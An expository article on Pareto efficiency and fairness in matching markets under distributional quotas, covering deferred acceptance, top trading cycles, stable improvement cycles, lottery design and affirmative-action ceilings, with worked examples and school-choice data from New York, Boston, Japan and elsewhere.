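# Pareto efficiency in matching under distributional quotas, and its conflict with fairness

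## What efficiency means when quotas limit the possible assignments

Matching theory is the study, in economics and computer science, of how to assign people to places when prices do not decide who gets what. It is usually applied to public schools, medical residencies, daycare centres and refugee resettlement. Applicants rank the places they would accept, each place has a ranking of the applicants, and a central office uses a fixed procedure, called a mechanism, to turn these rankings into an assignment. The field began in 1962, when David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published a paper on college admissions and marriage. Some of the markets it now covers are large. Kamada and Kojima (2013), in *Efficient Matching under Distributional Constraints*, put the Japanese residency match at around 8,000 doctors a year and Chinese graduate admissions at more than 400,000 students.

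Many of these markets have distributional quotas, which limit how people are spread across schools, regions or types, in addition to each school's own capacity. A government may want fewer doctors in its cities, a school district may want a racial balance in each school, and a town that takes in refugees may run out of places for children before it runs out of places for adults. The usual economic standard for a good assignment is Pareto efficiency, which means that no change would benefit someone without harming someone else. Economists who study quotas usually consider only the changes that the quotas permit.

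### Students, schools and feasible matchings

The basic model has finite sets of students and schools. In some applications, the two sides are instead doctors and hospitals, or families and localities. Each student has a strict preference order (one without ties) over the schools and the option of staying unmatched. A school is acceptable to a student if she prefers it to staying unmatched. Each school has a capacity (its number of seats) and a priority order (a strict ranking of the students). A matching assigns each student to at most one school.

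A priority order has the same form as a preference order, but it need not reflect anyone's welfare. In *School Choice*, the article that brought mechanism design to public school admissions, Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez (2003) treated schools as objects that students consume. State and local rules set the priorities, based on whether a student has a sibling at the school or lives within walking distance, with a lottery to break ties. A hospital, by contrast, has its own interest in which doctors it gets. Researchers therefore have to choose whether to count the schools' rankings as anyone's welfare, and they have chosen differently.

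A matching is feasible if it respects every capacity and every distributional quota. The most general way to describe feasibility is to list the permitted matchings, and Imamura and Kawase (2025), in *Efficient and strategy-proof mechanism under general constraints*, allow any such list. Many quotas depend only on how many students each college admits, so they can be described more briefly. Wakasugi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Compatible k-Relaxations of Fairness and Non-Wastefulness Under Hereditary Constraints*, give the example of two colleges that share a regional quota of four students. If ν₁ and ν₂ are the numbers of students at the two colleges, the quota permits exactly those pairs with ν₁ + ν₂ ≤ 4. Three students at one college and two at the other would exceed the quota, even if both colleges had enough seats.

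### Regional caps, type ceilings, minimum quotas and shared resources

Japan's medical match is the best-known case of a regional cap. In 2008 the government limited the number of medical residents in each of the country's 47 prefectures, because doctors were gathering in the cities and rural areas had too few. When a prefecture's cap is smaller than the combined capacity of its hospitals, some hospitals must leave positions empty even if doctors want them.

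A type ceiling limits how many students of one kind a school may take. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez reported in 2003 that Minneapolis let its schools' racial quotas differ from the district's average enrolment shares by up to 15 percentage points. Where 60 percent of students were majority and 40 percent minority, a school with 100 seats could admit at most 75 majority students and 55 minority students. Because these ceilings add up to 130, the school's mix could vary, but filling every seat required at least 45 majority and 25 minority students.

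Quotas can also set minimums. In Hungary, universities can declare a minimum number of students that a study area must attract before its courses open. *Efficient Allocation Mechanism with Endowments and Distributional Constraints* (Suzuki, Tamura and Yokoo, 2018) cites this practice as a motive for the theory, but its own model is stricter and allows no school to close. Each school *c* must receive at least *p* and at most *q* students, where both numbers are specific to the school, and every student must be assigned to a school.

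Resource limits are harder to reduce to a head count because people use different amounts of the resource. In *Priority Blockers*, Ehlers and Yenmez (2026) describe a refugee locality in Los Angeles with room for three children and three adults, a case from their calibration to 2017 data from HIAS, an American resettlement agency. Once the locality has taken a couple, it has one adult place left. The next family in priority order, with three children and two adults, no longer fits, but the family after it, a parent with one child, does. The number of children a Japanese daycare centre can take similarly depends on their ages, because national rules require one teacher for every three children under one year old, every six aged one or two, every twenty aged three, and every thirty aged four or five. Regional and resource limits can also combine, as in *Two-Sided Matching with Resource-Regional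 Caps* (2025), which is about resources that several colleges in a region share. If there is only one resource and every student needs one unit of it, the limit becomes an ordinary regional cap.

Regional caps, type ceilings and limits on a shared resource are hereditary constraints, which means that a feasible matching stays feasible when some students leave. Minimum quotas are not hereditary, since one departure can push a school below its minimum.

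### Pareto efficiency within the quotas

A matching μ Pareto dominates another matching μ′ if every student finds μ at least as good as μ′ and at least one student finds it strictly better. In symbols, μ(*i*) ⪰ᵢ μ′(*i*) for every student *i*, and μ(*i*) ≻ᵢ μ′(*i*) for some student *i*, where μ(*i*) is the school that student *i* gets. A feasible matching is constrained Pareto efficient if no other feasible matching Pareto dominates it. Suzuki and colleagues explain in a footnote that "constrained" means that only feasible matchings are compared.

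Suppose two schools, North and South, have one seat each, but a joint cap lets them admit only one student between them. Ana will accept only North, and Ben will accept only South. If Ana gets North, the only way to help Ben is to give him South, and the cap would then force Ana out. The matching that places only Ana is therefore efficient, and by the same reasoning so is the one that places only Ben. Placing neither is inefficient, because either student could be given a seat without harming the other. Placing both would Pareto dominate all three matchings, but the cap forbids it, so it does not make the matchings that place one student inefficient.

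The test gives no reason to prefer Ana to Ben, or to prefer placing more people. Suppose all three families in the Los Angeles case want that locality and have nowhere else to go. Taking the couple together with the parent and child is efficient. Taking only the family of five is also efficient, because neither of the other families would fit beside it. Pareto efficiency does not rank the first matching, which serves two families and four people, against the second, which serves one family and five people.

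### Waste, envy and stability

Nonwastefulness is a weaker requirement than efficiency. A matching is nonwasteful if no student can move alone to a school she prefers while the matching stays feasible. A nonwasteful matching can still have empty seats. When Ana has North, for example, South's seat is empty, but Ben cannot take it because of the joint cap.

Whether a move is feasible also depends on the seat that the student leaves. In a region that has reached its cap, a doctor can still move between two hospitals, because the region's total stays the same. A student at a school with exactly its minimum enrolment cannot leave. The definition in *Fairness and efficiency trade-off in two-sided matching* (Cho, Kimura and colleagues, 2024) accounts for both cases by removing the student from her old school before checking whether the new matching is feasible.

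Every efficient matching is nonwasteful. If a student could feasibly move alone to a school she prefers, she would be better off and nobody else's place would change, so the new matching would dominate the old one. But a nonwasteful matching can be inefficient, because some improvements need two or more students to move together. Suppose the joint cap is removed and Ana and Ben find both schools acceptable. Ana still prefers North and Ben still prefers South, but Ana is assigned to South and Ben to North. Both schools are full, so neither student can move alone and the matching is nonwasteful, yet both would gain from a swap. A quota that depends only on the number of students at each school could not prevent the swap, because those numbers would stay the same.

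Fairness, unlike efficiency and nonwastefulness, depends on priorities. A student has justified envy if she prefers a school to her own assignment and that school admitted someone with lower priority than hers. A matching is fair if no student has justified envy. Fairness alone guarantees very little because a matching that places no student anywhere is fair, as Cho and colleagues point out.

This definition is also stricter than it looks under quotas, because it counts envy even when the school could not have taken the envious student. If the Los Angeles locality takes the couple and then the parent and child, the family of five has justified envy toward the parent and child, although removing them would still leave only one adult place. Some readers have objected that a complaint nobody can satisfy should not count. Kamada and Kojima (2023), in *Fair Matching under Constraints*, answer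 that some institutions follow the strict rule. The University of Oxford states that it judges applicants with disabilities on academic merit and potential alone, even though these applicants may cost more to accommodate. After major earthquakes in Japan, some shelters handed out no supplies when they did not have enough for everyone. These cases are good evidence that people sometimes want strict fairness. But the shelters' rule left people without supplies that were available, and a resettlement agency with an empty room might reasonably decide otherwise.

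A matching is individually rational if every student likes her assignment at least as much as her outside option or, if she already holds a place, at least as much as that place. Teachers who ask for a transfer, for example, can expect to keep their current post if they aren't offered a better one. Under hereditary quotas, an efficient matching never forces a student into an unacceptable school, because she could leave without violating any quota. Minimum quotas remove this guarantee. If a school must have one student and only one student exists, placing her there is the only feasible matching, so it is efficient even if she would rather stay at home.

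A matching is stable if it is feasible, individually rational, fair and nonwasteful. Gale and Shapley instead defined stability through blocking pairs. A student and a school block a matching if she prefers that school to her assignment and the school either has a free seat or ranks her above someone it admitted. The two definitions agree when capacities are the only constraints, but they can differ under quotas, as in the example with the joint cap. If Ana has North, Ben and South block the matching, since South has an empty seat and Ben wants it. If Ben has South, Ana and North block it. Every feasible matching in this market has a blocking pair, yet placing Ana alone is fair, and it is nonwasteful because the cap keeps Ben out. Kamada and Kojima faced the same problem in their work on the Japanese match and proposed new stability concepts for regional caps.

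The definition of stability built on fairness and nonwastefulness can also be impossible to satisfy. In Los Angeles, fairness requires the locality to admit families in priority order without skipping any. It has room for the couple, but not for the family of five as well. If it stops at the couple, it wastes room that the parent and child could use. If it takes the parent and child, the family of five has justified envy. If it takes no one, it wastes even more room. No stable matching exists. The problem extends beyond small constructed examples. Kamada and Kojima ran 250 simulations with daycare data from two Japanese cities and did not find a stable matching in any of them.

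### Three uses of "constrained efficient"

Economists have used "constrained efficient" for three different properties. In 2003, Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez used it for the property in the example of Ana and Ben under the joint cap, which considers only students' preferences and compares a matching with every other matching that respects the quotas. This property is efficiency for students, and it is what "efficient" means without a qualifier.

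In their paper on regional caps, Kamada and Kojima count the hospitals' preferences as well as the doctors'. They call a feasible matching efficient if no other feasible matching is at least as good for every doctor and every hospital, and better for at least one of them. The hospitals' preferences reflect their capacities, because a hospital ranks any group of doctors larger than its capacity below having no doctors.

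Whether a matching is efficient can depend on whether the schools' rankings count as preferences. Ana is at South and prefers North, while Ben is at North and prefers South. Suppose that North ranks Ben above Ana and South ranks Ana above Ben. Swapping the two would give each student the school they prefer, but each school would get the student it ranks lower. If only the students' preferences count, the swap is a Pareto improvement, so the existing matching is inefficient. If the schools' rankings also count, the swap is not a Pareto improvement, and every other change would harm a student, so the existing matching is efficient.

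When students' preferences are strict, efficiency for both sides is a weaker requirement than efficiency for students. Any matching that is efficient for students is also efficient for both sides, because every other feasible matching gives some student a different place and must leave at least one student worse off. But a matching can be efficient for both sides and still be wasteful. For example, a doctor may work at one hospital while a hospital she prefers is empty and would accept her. Moving her would make the first hospital worse off, because it would lose a doctor. Kamada and Kojima require a form of stability as well as efficiency.

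Other authors require a matching to respect priorities and look for efficiency only among the matchings that do. Erdil and Kumano (2019), in *Efficiency and Stability under Substitutable Priorities with Ties*, call an assignment constrained efficient if it is stable and no other stable assignment Pareto dominates it for students. *Smart Lotteries in School Choice* (2026) uses the term the same way. When schools have strict priorities and capacities are the only constraint, exactly one matching is constrained efficient, and Gale and Shapley's deferred acceptance procedure finds it. When priorities have ties, there can be several. Under distributional quotas, stable matchings may not exist, so the natural counterpart is a matching that is undominated among fair matchings, meaning that it is fair and no other fair feasible matching Pareto dominates it.

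A matching of this kind can still be inefficient for students. With only Ana and Ben in the market, the swap gives both students their first choice, so neither envies the other. The swapped matching is therefore fair, and it dominates the original one. Then a third student, Cleo, arrives, who wants only North. North ranks Ben first, Cleo second and Ana third, while South still ranks Ana first and Ben second.

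| Matching | Fair | Efficient for students | Efficient for both sides | Undominated among fair matchings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana at South, Ben at North, Cleo unmatched | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ana at North, Ben at South, Cleo unmatched | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Cleo has no justified envy while Ben holds North, because Ben outranks her. After the swap Ana holds North, and Cleo has justified envy because she outranks Ana. This makes the swap unfair, even though Cleo gets no seat in either matching. The swap is the only change that would help Ana or Ben without hurting the other, so no fair matching Pareto dominates the original, although the swap would make both of them better off. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez use an example with the same structure but no distributional quota, which they credit to Alvin Roth, to prove that eliminating justified envy can conflict with Pareto efficiency.

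### Truthful reporting

A mechanism uses the preferences students report, so its matching may be efficient for those preferences but inefficient for the true ones. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez made this point about the mechanism Boston was using at the time. Its outcome was Pareto efficient when reports were truthful. But a child who did not list a school first lost her priority there to the children who did, so parents had good reason to misstate their preferences. When they did, the outcome was unlikely to be efficient.

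A mechanism is strategy-proof if no student can gain by misreporting her preferences, whatever the others report. Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof when only capacities bind, and so is serial dictatorship, in which students choose in a fixed order. Group strategy-proofness extends the requirement to coalitions. Kamada and Kojima's version rules out joint misreports from which every member of the coalition strictly gains. Imamura and Kawase's stronger version also rules out those from which some member gains and none loses.

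These definitions cover students only. Roth showed in 1982 that no mechanism can always produce a stable matching and also be strategy-proof for both sides, even without distributional quotas. Leaving schools out matters little in public school choice, where an authority sets the priorities and schools have nothing to misreport. Cho and colleagues make a similar argument for colleges, suggesting that college rankings must rest on objective grounds. The argument is less convincing for employers who rank applicants on their own judgement.

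### Taking the quotas as given

A matching is efficient under quotas if no other matching that the quotas allow would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. This test takes the quotas as given. In the model of the Japanese match, for example, regional caps are "a primitive of the environment". A stricter quota can therefore make an inefficient matching efficient by forbidding the alternatives that dominated it. If a quota permits only one matching, that matching is efficient, however bad it is for everyone. Showing that a mechanism is efficient under a quota does not justify the quota, and Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez acknowledge that racial quotas can cause efficiency losses.

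The losses from rigid quotas can be large. Most Japanese municipalities fix the number of daycare seats for each age group in advance, although national staffing rules would let a centre exchange infant places for places for older children. Kamada and Kojima compared the fixed seats with the flexible rule, using data from Yamagata, a rural city, and Bunkyo, an urban one. Under each rule they computed the best fair matching for families, meaning the one that every family likes at least as well as any other fair matching. Moving to the flexible rule gave 60 percent of the children in Yamagata and 52 percent in Bunkyo a daycare centre that their families strictly preferred, and made none worse off. The number of children without a place fell by 88 percent in Yamagata and 49 percent in Bunkyo.

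This kind of comparison is informative about daycare because the families in the data are the people the service is for. It would be less informative about the Japanese regional caps, which are meant to bring doctors to rural patients. None of the rankings include patients' interests, so a calculation of what doctors lose under the caps would leave out the policy's benefit.

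## Deferred acceptance and serial dictatorship with school capacities alone, 1962 to 2009

Economists first worked out how efficiency, fairness and strategy-proofness conflict in markets where school capacities are the only limit. Many mechanisms for markets with quotas adapt deferred acceptance, serial dictatorship or top trading cycles from this simpler setting.

Alvin Roth's example from 1982, which Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez use, distinguishes the three. Schools a, b and c have one seat each, and students 1, 2 and 3 would all rather attend any school than none. The example has the same structure as the case of Ana, Ben and Cleo.

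| Student | Preferences, best first | School | Priorities, highest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b, a, c | a | 1, 3, 2 |
| 2 | a, b, c | b | 2, 1, 3 |
| 3 | a, b, c | c | 2, 1, 3 |

### Deferred acceptance

*College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (Gale and Shapley, 1962) introduced deferred acceptance (DA). Every student applies to her first choice. Each school provisionally keeps its highest-priority applicants, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to the next school on their lists, and each school again keeps the highest-priority students among its new applicants and those it already held. When the rejections stop, the provisional places become final.

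In the example, student 1 applies to b, while students 2 and 3 apply to a. School a keeps student 3, who has higher priority there, and rejects student 2. Student 2 then applies to b and displaces student 1, who applies to a and displaces student 3. Student 3 applies to b, is rejected, and ends up at c. The final matching places student 1 at a, student 2 at b and student 3 at c.

DA always produces a fair matching. If a student prefers some school to her assignment, she applied there and was rejected in favor of students with higher priority, whom the school could later replace only with students of still higher priority. The matching is also nonwasteful, because a school that has rejected an acceptable applicant is full and stays full.

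Every student likes the DA outcome at least as well as any other fair matching. To see why, suppose that DA sometimes rejects a student from a school that she would get in some fair matching, and consider the first time this happens. Call the student *i* and the school *s*. At that moment *s* is full of students who outrank *i*. In the fair matching *i* has a seat at *s*, so at least one of those students, *j*, does not. Student *j* applies to schools in order of preference, and no school that she could get in a fair matching has rejected her yet, so she prefers *s* to her place in the fair matching. She would then have justified envy toward *i*, so the matching would not be fair. Michel Balinski and Tayfun Sönmez applied this theory to centralised admissions in 1999, including those in Turkey, where exam scores determine university priorities and the law forbids justified envy.

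DA is also strategy-proof, as Lester Dubins and David Freedman showed in 1981 and Roth in 1982. Student 1, for instance, cannot get b by listing it as her only acceptable school. Student 2 would displace her there as before, and she would end up without a school.

But the DA outcome in the example is inefficient. Students 1 and 2 each hold the other's first choice, and a swap would help both while student 3 stayed at c. The swap would be unfair to student 3, because a ranks her above student 2. Yet her application to a did her no good. It sent student 2 to b, which sent student 1 to a, which pushed student 3 out again. If she had skipped a and b and applied straight to c, she would have ended up at the same school and the other two would have gotten their first choices. Efficiency-adjusted DA, a later mechanism by Onur Kesten, uses such harmless concessions.

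### Serial dictatorship and top trading cycles

Under serial dictatorship (SD), the students choose one at a time in a fixed order. In the order 1, 2, 3, student 1 takes b, student 2 takes a, and student 3 takes c. This is the matching that the swap would produce. SD is always efficient when capacities are the only constraints. The first student has her favourite school, so an improvement that harms nobody must leave her there. The second has the best of what remains, so she must stay too, and the same holds for each later student. SD is strategy-proof because a student's report does not affect which seats are left when her turn comes.

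Universities commonly use SD with a random order to allocate dormitory rooms. It suits schools less well because it applies the same order of students at every school, while a sibling or a nearby home gives a child priority at some schools and not others. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez therefore proposed a version of top trading cycles, a procedure that David Gale had devised for trading houses. Each student points to her favourite school, and each school points to the student with the highest priority there. Since there are finitely many students and schools, at least one cycle must form. Every student in a cycle takes a seat at the school she points to and leaves the procedure. The remaining students and the schools with seats left then point again.

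In the example, student 1 points to b, b points to student 2, student 2 points to a, and a points to student 1. The two students trade their priorities, and student 3 gets c. Top trading cycles is efficient for much the same reason as SD. Students who leave in the first step get their favourite school, and those who leave later get their favourite among the schools that still have seats. It is strategy-proof because a student cannot break up the earlier cycles that take the seats she wants. If all schools share one priority order, the procedure reduces to SD in that order.

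Neither procedure is fair, as student 3's justified envy at a shows. Top trading cycles can also create justified envy even when a fair and efficient matching exists. Suppose that student 2's preferences were a, c, b instead. DA would place student 1 at b, student 2 at c and student 3 at a, which is both fair and efficient. Top trading cycles would still let students 1 and 2 trade, leaving student 3 with her last choice instead of her first. Top trading cycles therefore improves on DA in the original example but not in general.

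Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez thought the choice between DA and top trading cycles should depend on what a priority means. In Turkey it is an entitlement, which favours DA. In Columbus, Ohio, some schools guaranteed seats to local children and used a lottery for everyone else. Top trading cycles would give the local children a seat at least as good as the guaranteed one, and justified envy would arise only from lottery numbers. DA also has an advantage when districts merge their admissions. If each district used DA before the merger and outsiders have lower priority than residents afterwards, running DA for the whole area makes no student worse off, which top trading cycles does not guarantee.

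### When fairness and efficiency are compatible

The conflict in the example would arise under any mechanism. There are as many seats as students, and every student wants a seat, so an efficient matching must fill all three schools, and only six matchings do so.

| Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 | Efficient | Who has justified envy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | c | No, students 1 and 2 would swap | Nobody |
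| b | a | c | Yes | Student 3, at a |
| b | c | a | Yes | Student 2, at b |
| c | b | a | Yes | Student 1, at a |
| c | a | b | Yes | Student 1, at a and b; student 3, at a |
| a | c | b | No, students 1 and 3 would swap | Students 1 and 2, at b |

SD can reach each of the four efficient matchings with a suitable order, but none of them is fair. Showing this does not require listing the efficient matchings. DA's outcome is the best fair matching for every student, so it dominates every other fair matching. If another matching dominates DA's outcome, no fair matching is efficient.

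Roth's 1982 paper also shows that no individually rational matching makes every student strictly better off than DA does, so any such alternative leaves at least one student, here student 3, no better off. If the schools' rankings count as preferences, the DA outcome is efficient when both students and schools are considered.

Whether the conflict can arise depends on the priorities. Ergin (2002), in *Efficient Resource Allocation on the Basis of Priorities*, found that DA is efficient for every possible set of student preferences if and only if the priorities contain no cycle. A cycle consists of two schools, *s* and *t*, and three students, *i*, *j* and *k*, such that *s* ranks *i* above *j* and *j* above *k*, while *t* ranks *k* above *i*. Seats must also be scarce enough for the three students to compete. If *s* has *q* seats and *t* has *r*, there must be *q* − 1 other students whom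 *s* ranks above *j*, and a separate group of *r* − 1 others whom *t* ranks above *i*. Narita (2021), in *Comment on "Efficient Resource Allocation on the Basis of Priorities"*, found two errors in Ergin's proof but proved the theorem another way.

In the three-student example, school a ranks student 1 above student 3 and student 3 above student 2, while b ranks student 2 above student 1. This is a cycle, and with one seat per school the scarcity requirement holds automatically. A priority order that all schools share contains no cycle, since no school would rank *k* above *i*. Ordinary neighbourhood priorities can easily create one. Suppose that *i* lives near *s*, *k* lives near *t*, and *j* lives near neither. If both schools give priority to students who live nearby and the lottery at *s* puts *j* ahead of *k*, there is a cycle wherever seats are scarce enough. A cycle means only that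 DA would be inefficient for some preferences, and how often students actually have such preferences is an empirical question.

Kesten (2006), in *On two competing mechanisms for priority-based allocation problems*, found a similar condition for top trading cycles. The mechanism is fair exactly when the priorities satisfy this condition, and it then produces the same outcome as DA. Because that outcome is both fair and efficient, priorities that satisfy Kesten's condition must also satisfy Ergin's.

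### Tied priorities and stable improvement cycles

So far every school has ranked the students strictly. Real schools usually give large groups of children the same priority, such as all those with a sibling at the school, and use a lottery to order each group. DA then treats the lottery order as part of the priorities. The outcome is stable under the original priorities, but the lottery may rule out improvements that those priorities would allow.

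Suppose that school a in the example had no priorities and drew lots. If the draw is 1, 3, 2, DA produces the same inefficient matching as before. But student 3 now outranks student 2 at a only by luck, so the swap gives nobody justified envy under the original priorities. This is the only one of the six possible draws that blocks a fair improvement.

In 2003, Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez suggested that one lottery shared by all schools would avoid any extra loss of efficiency. This is true when every school ranks all students equally, but the example shows that it can fail when some schools have their own priorities. Erdil and Ergin (2008), in *What's the Matter with Tie-Breaking?*, devised a procedure to recover these losses, starting from a stable matching. For each school, it lists the students who prefer that school to their own assignment, and keeps only those whom nobody else on the list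 outranks. A stable improvement cycle is a ring of students, all with seats, in which each student is on the shortened list for the next one's school. If each student takes the next one's seat, they all gain. The new matching is still fair, because nobody who still wants one of those seats outranks the student who took it.

Students 2 and 3 both want a. With a lottery at a, neither outranks the other, so both stay on its list. Students 1 and 3 want b, but b ranks student 1 higher, so only she stays on its list. Students 1 and 2 therefore form a cycle and swap. With the original strict priorities at a, student 3 would remove student 2 from a's list, and there would be no cycle. Erdil and Ergin proved that a stable matching without a stable improvement cycle is undominated among stable matchings. Repeating the procedure always leads to such a matching, and a computer can find each cycle quickly.

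The order of the trades can affect the final matching. *Smart Lotteries in School Choice*, the 2026 paper on random priorities, gives an example with six students in which starting with the largest cycle leads to an average rank of 1.33 on the students' lists, where 1 is a first choice. Starting with a smaller cycle leaves room for a second one and improves the average to 1.17. Finding the best final matching is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large case. The same paper reports a bug in Erdil and Ergin's published simulation code, which sometimes returned unstable matchings. This casts some doubt on the size of their simulated gains, but not on their theorem.

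Priorities can also be incomplete in ways that simple ties do not capture. A school might ignore differences of fewer than ten points on an exam. A student with 100 points then has priority over one with 84, but a student with 92 has the same standing as either of them. Kitahara and Okumura (2026), in *Stable Improvement Cycle Mechanism Versus Efficiency-adjusted Deferred Acceptance Mechanism*, showed that under such priorities the two mechanisms in the title can reach exactly the same matchings, namely all the stable matchings that no other stable matching dominates.

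Their result requires priorities to be transitive, meaning that if one student outranks a second, and the second outranks a third, the first must outrank the third. This can fail if students may waive their priority in favour of particular people. Kitahara and Okumura give an example in which three students could make a fair three-way trade, but the search for stable improvement cycles misses it. One of the three wants a seat that the trade would give to another, whom she outranks, so the search excludes the other student from that seat. She would not mind losing the seat, since the trade gives her a school she prefers. Efficiency-adjusted DA finds this trade, but in a different example it produces an unfair matching. Whether any mechanism can avoid both failures is still an open problem.

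Stable improvement cycles also weaken the incentive to report truthfully. Erdil and Ergin proved this with an example of three students and three one-seat schools, x, y and z. Students 1 and 2 both rank the schools x, y, z, and student 3 likes z best. School x ranks student 3 first and the other two equally, while z ranks student 1 first, student 2 second and student 3 last. In both stable matchings that no other stable matching dominates, student 3 gets z, one of the other two gets x, and the other gets y. Whichever of these matchings a mechanism picks, the student who gets y can gain by falsely reporting z as her second choice. She outranks student 3 at z, so leaving her at y would be unfair under the reported preferences, and the mechanism must give her x instead.

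### What truthful reporting costs in New York and Boston

Giving up stability as well does not avoid this problem. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth (2009), in *Strategy-proofness versus Efficiency in Matching with Indifferences*, proved that no strategy-proof mechanism dominates DA, however the ties are broken. A mechanism dominates DA if it is always at least as good for every student and sometimes better for someone. Kesten had shown in 2004 that no mechanism that is both strategy-proof and efficient can dominate DA, and the later theorem drops the efficiency requirement.

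The proof first shows that any matching that dominates the DA outcome gives seats to exactly the same students. No student with a seat under DA can lose it, since that would make her worse off. If an additional student had a seat, some school would have more students than under DA. That school must have had an empty seat under DA, and a student who newly joined it would prefer it to her DA assignment. This is impossible because DA is nonwasteful.

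Suppose that a strategy-proof mechanism dominates DA and that, for some preferences, it gives a student a school *t* that she prefers to her DA assignment. If she instead reports *t* as her only acceptable school, DA must leave her without a seat, because otherwise she could use this report to manipulate DA. The other mechanism gives seats to the same students as DA, so it must also leave her without one. But if *t* really were the only school she wanted, she could get it by submitting her original list, so the mechanism cannot be strategy-proof.

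Under the theorem, SD and top trading cycles remain reasonable strategy-proof alternatives to DA. Both are efficient, so DA does not dominate them either. They help some students relative to DA and may harm others.

Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth helped New York City redesign its high school admissions in 2003, when more than 90,000 students a year entered the match. City officials at first wanted to draw a new random number for each student at each programme, which they considered fairer. The economists preferred a single number for each student, and the city agreed after seeing a comparison based on submitted preferences. In the 2006–07 data, a single number gave about 32,105 eighth graders their first choice, compared with 29,850 under separate numbers, but left about 190 more students without a place.

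They then used the same data to estimate how many students could gain from further trades, averaging over 250 lottery draws. Stable improvement cycles moved about 1,488 students, or 1.9 percent, to schools they preferred without harming anyone. In all 250 draws, another stable matching dominated the DA outcome. Trades made without regard to fairness helped another 4,297 students, or 5.5 percent, and raised the number with their first choice to about 34,708. The number of students without a place stayed at 5,613 throughout, as the first step of the proof requires.

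The second group of trades would have been hard to defend because about 34,900 students, more than 40 percent of the sample, would have been passed over by a school they preferred in favour of someone it ranked lower. More than 90 percent of these conflicts involved programmes that ranked applicants themselves. Such a programme might go outside the match to admit the student it preferred, as some New York schools had done under the old system by concealing seats.

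In Boston, stable improvement cycles helped an average of only 6.5 of the roughly 2,900 applicants to elementary school in 2006–07, and ignoring fairness helped another 0.26. The economists suspected that preferences followed a different pattern there because of geography, transport and the children's younger age. The difference between the two cities suggests that the conflict between fairness and efficiency, which can be severe in theory, can matter little in a particular district.

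The researchers could measure the losses in New York only because DA gives families little reason to misreport their preferences, although a limit of twelve schools per list somewhat weakened the incentive to report truthfully. A mechanism that carried out the trades would give families a reason to change their lists, and nobody knew what they would then submit. New York did not adopt stable improvement cycles.

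### Choosing the lottery before the draw

Stable improvement cycles start from a matching that the lottery has already produced. *Smart Lotteries in School Choice* instead changes the probabilities before the draw. It looks for a lottery over stable matchings that gives every student at least as high a chance as DA does of getting her first choice, of getting one of her top two, and so on down her list, and that raises at least one of these chances for at least one student. On average, every student does at least as well under such a lottery as under DA, however strongly she feels about each school.

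A four-student example shows where the gains come from. Students 1 and 2 compete for one popular school, and students 3 and 4 compete for another. Students 1 and 3 have the same second choice, as do students 2 and 4. With an ordinary lottery, students 1 and 3 sometimes both lose and then compete for their shared second choice. Each student gets her first choice with probability 1/2, her second with probability 3/8 and her third with probability 1/8. The improved lottery coordinates the two draws so that either students 1 and 4 win or students 2 and 3 do. Each student then gets her first or second choice with equal probability and never her third. Stable improvement cycles could not have achieved this gain, because every matching the ordinary lottery produces is already efficient.

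Checking whether such a lottery can be improved is computationally hard, even if every school has one seat and no student lists more than three schools. The method in *Smart Lotteries* starts with a sample of stable matchings and finds the best mix of them. It then searches for another stable matching that would improve the mix, and repeats. In data on 152 families applying to kindergartens in Harku, Estonia, under one way of setting priorities, the method gave 74 percent of the children better chances than DA did, while stable improvement cycles helped 11 percent. But the average gain for the children who benefited was only about a twentieth of a place on their lists.

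In 2023 data on about 5,000 students in Ghent, Belgium, the new method improved the chances of 23 percent of them relative to DA, compared with 16 percent for stable improvement cycles. However, most of the improvement in average rank came from placing roughly two more students. The calculation counts an unplaced student as receiving her 76th choice, so each additional placement has a large effect on the average.

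The incentive problem remains even with lotteries, because no strategy-proof mechanism can always choose a lottery among stable matchings that no other such lottery improves on. The example with schools x, y and z proves this. Such a lottery can only mix the two undominated stable matchings there, so at least one of students 1 and 2 risks getting y. That student can guarantee herself x by falsely listing z second.

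## Quotas by student type, 2003 to 2014

Many American school districts that let families choose a school also controlled each school's racial mix, some under court order and others voluntarily. In 2003, Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez therefore adapted both DA and top trading cycles to handle ceilings on the number of students of each type at a school. Later research found that a ceiling can harm the students it is meant to help, and economists began to design softer quotas that don't leave a seat empty if a student wants it.

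### Deferred acceptance and top trading cycles with ceilings

Under DA with type ceilings, each school goes through its applicants in priority order. It holds an applicant if it has a free seat and has not reached the ceiling for her type, and otherwise rejects her. The mechanism is still strategy-proof.

With only two types, this is the same as running ordinary DA after dividing each school into three. The Minneapolis school with 100 seats and ceilings of 75 majority and 55 minority students becomes one school with 45 seats for majority students only, one with 25 seats for minority students only, and one with 30 seats open to both. If the ceilings add up to the school's capacity, there are no open seats, and the district can run DA separately for each type.

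The outcome is fair among students of the same type. A student can have justified envy toward someone of another type, but only at a school where her own type has reached its ceiling.

In top trading cycles with ceilings, each school also counts the places left for each type, and students point only to schools with room for their type. The outcome is efficient among matchings that respect the ceilings, for the same reason that it is efficient without ceilings, and the mechanism is still strategy-proof. Deferred acceptance can be inefficient with or without ceilings.

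### How a ceiling can hurt minority students

Kojima (2012), in *School choice: Impossibilities for affirmative action*, showed that affirmative action can make every minority student worse off. In some markets this happens under every stable mechanism, and it can also happen under top trading cycles. Under the definition of stability used here, a majority student has no claim to a seat at a school that has filled its majority quota with higher-priority majority students.

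Three students and two schools are enough to show the problem. Students s1 and s2 belong to the majority and s3 to the minority. School c1 has two seats and c2 has one.

| Student | Preferences, best first | School | Priorities, highest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 (majority) | c1 | c1 (two seats) | s1, s2, s3 |
| s2 (majority) | c1, c2 | c2 (one seat) | s2, s3, s1 |
| s3 (minority) | c2, c1 | | |

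Without a quota, s1 and s2 go to c1 and s3 goes to c2, so everyone gets her first choice. Now suppose the district wants more minority students at c1 and limits it to one majority student. The majority students s1 and s2 both apply there, and c1 keeps s1 and rejects s2 although it has a free seat. Student s2 then applies to c2, where she outranks s3. Student s3, a minority student, loses her first choice and takes the free seat at c1, so the ceiling brings a minority student to c1 but leaves her worse off.

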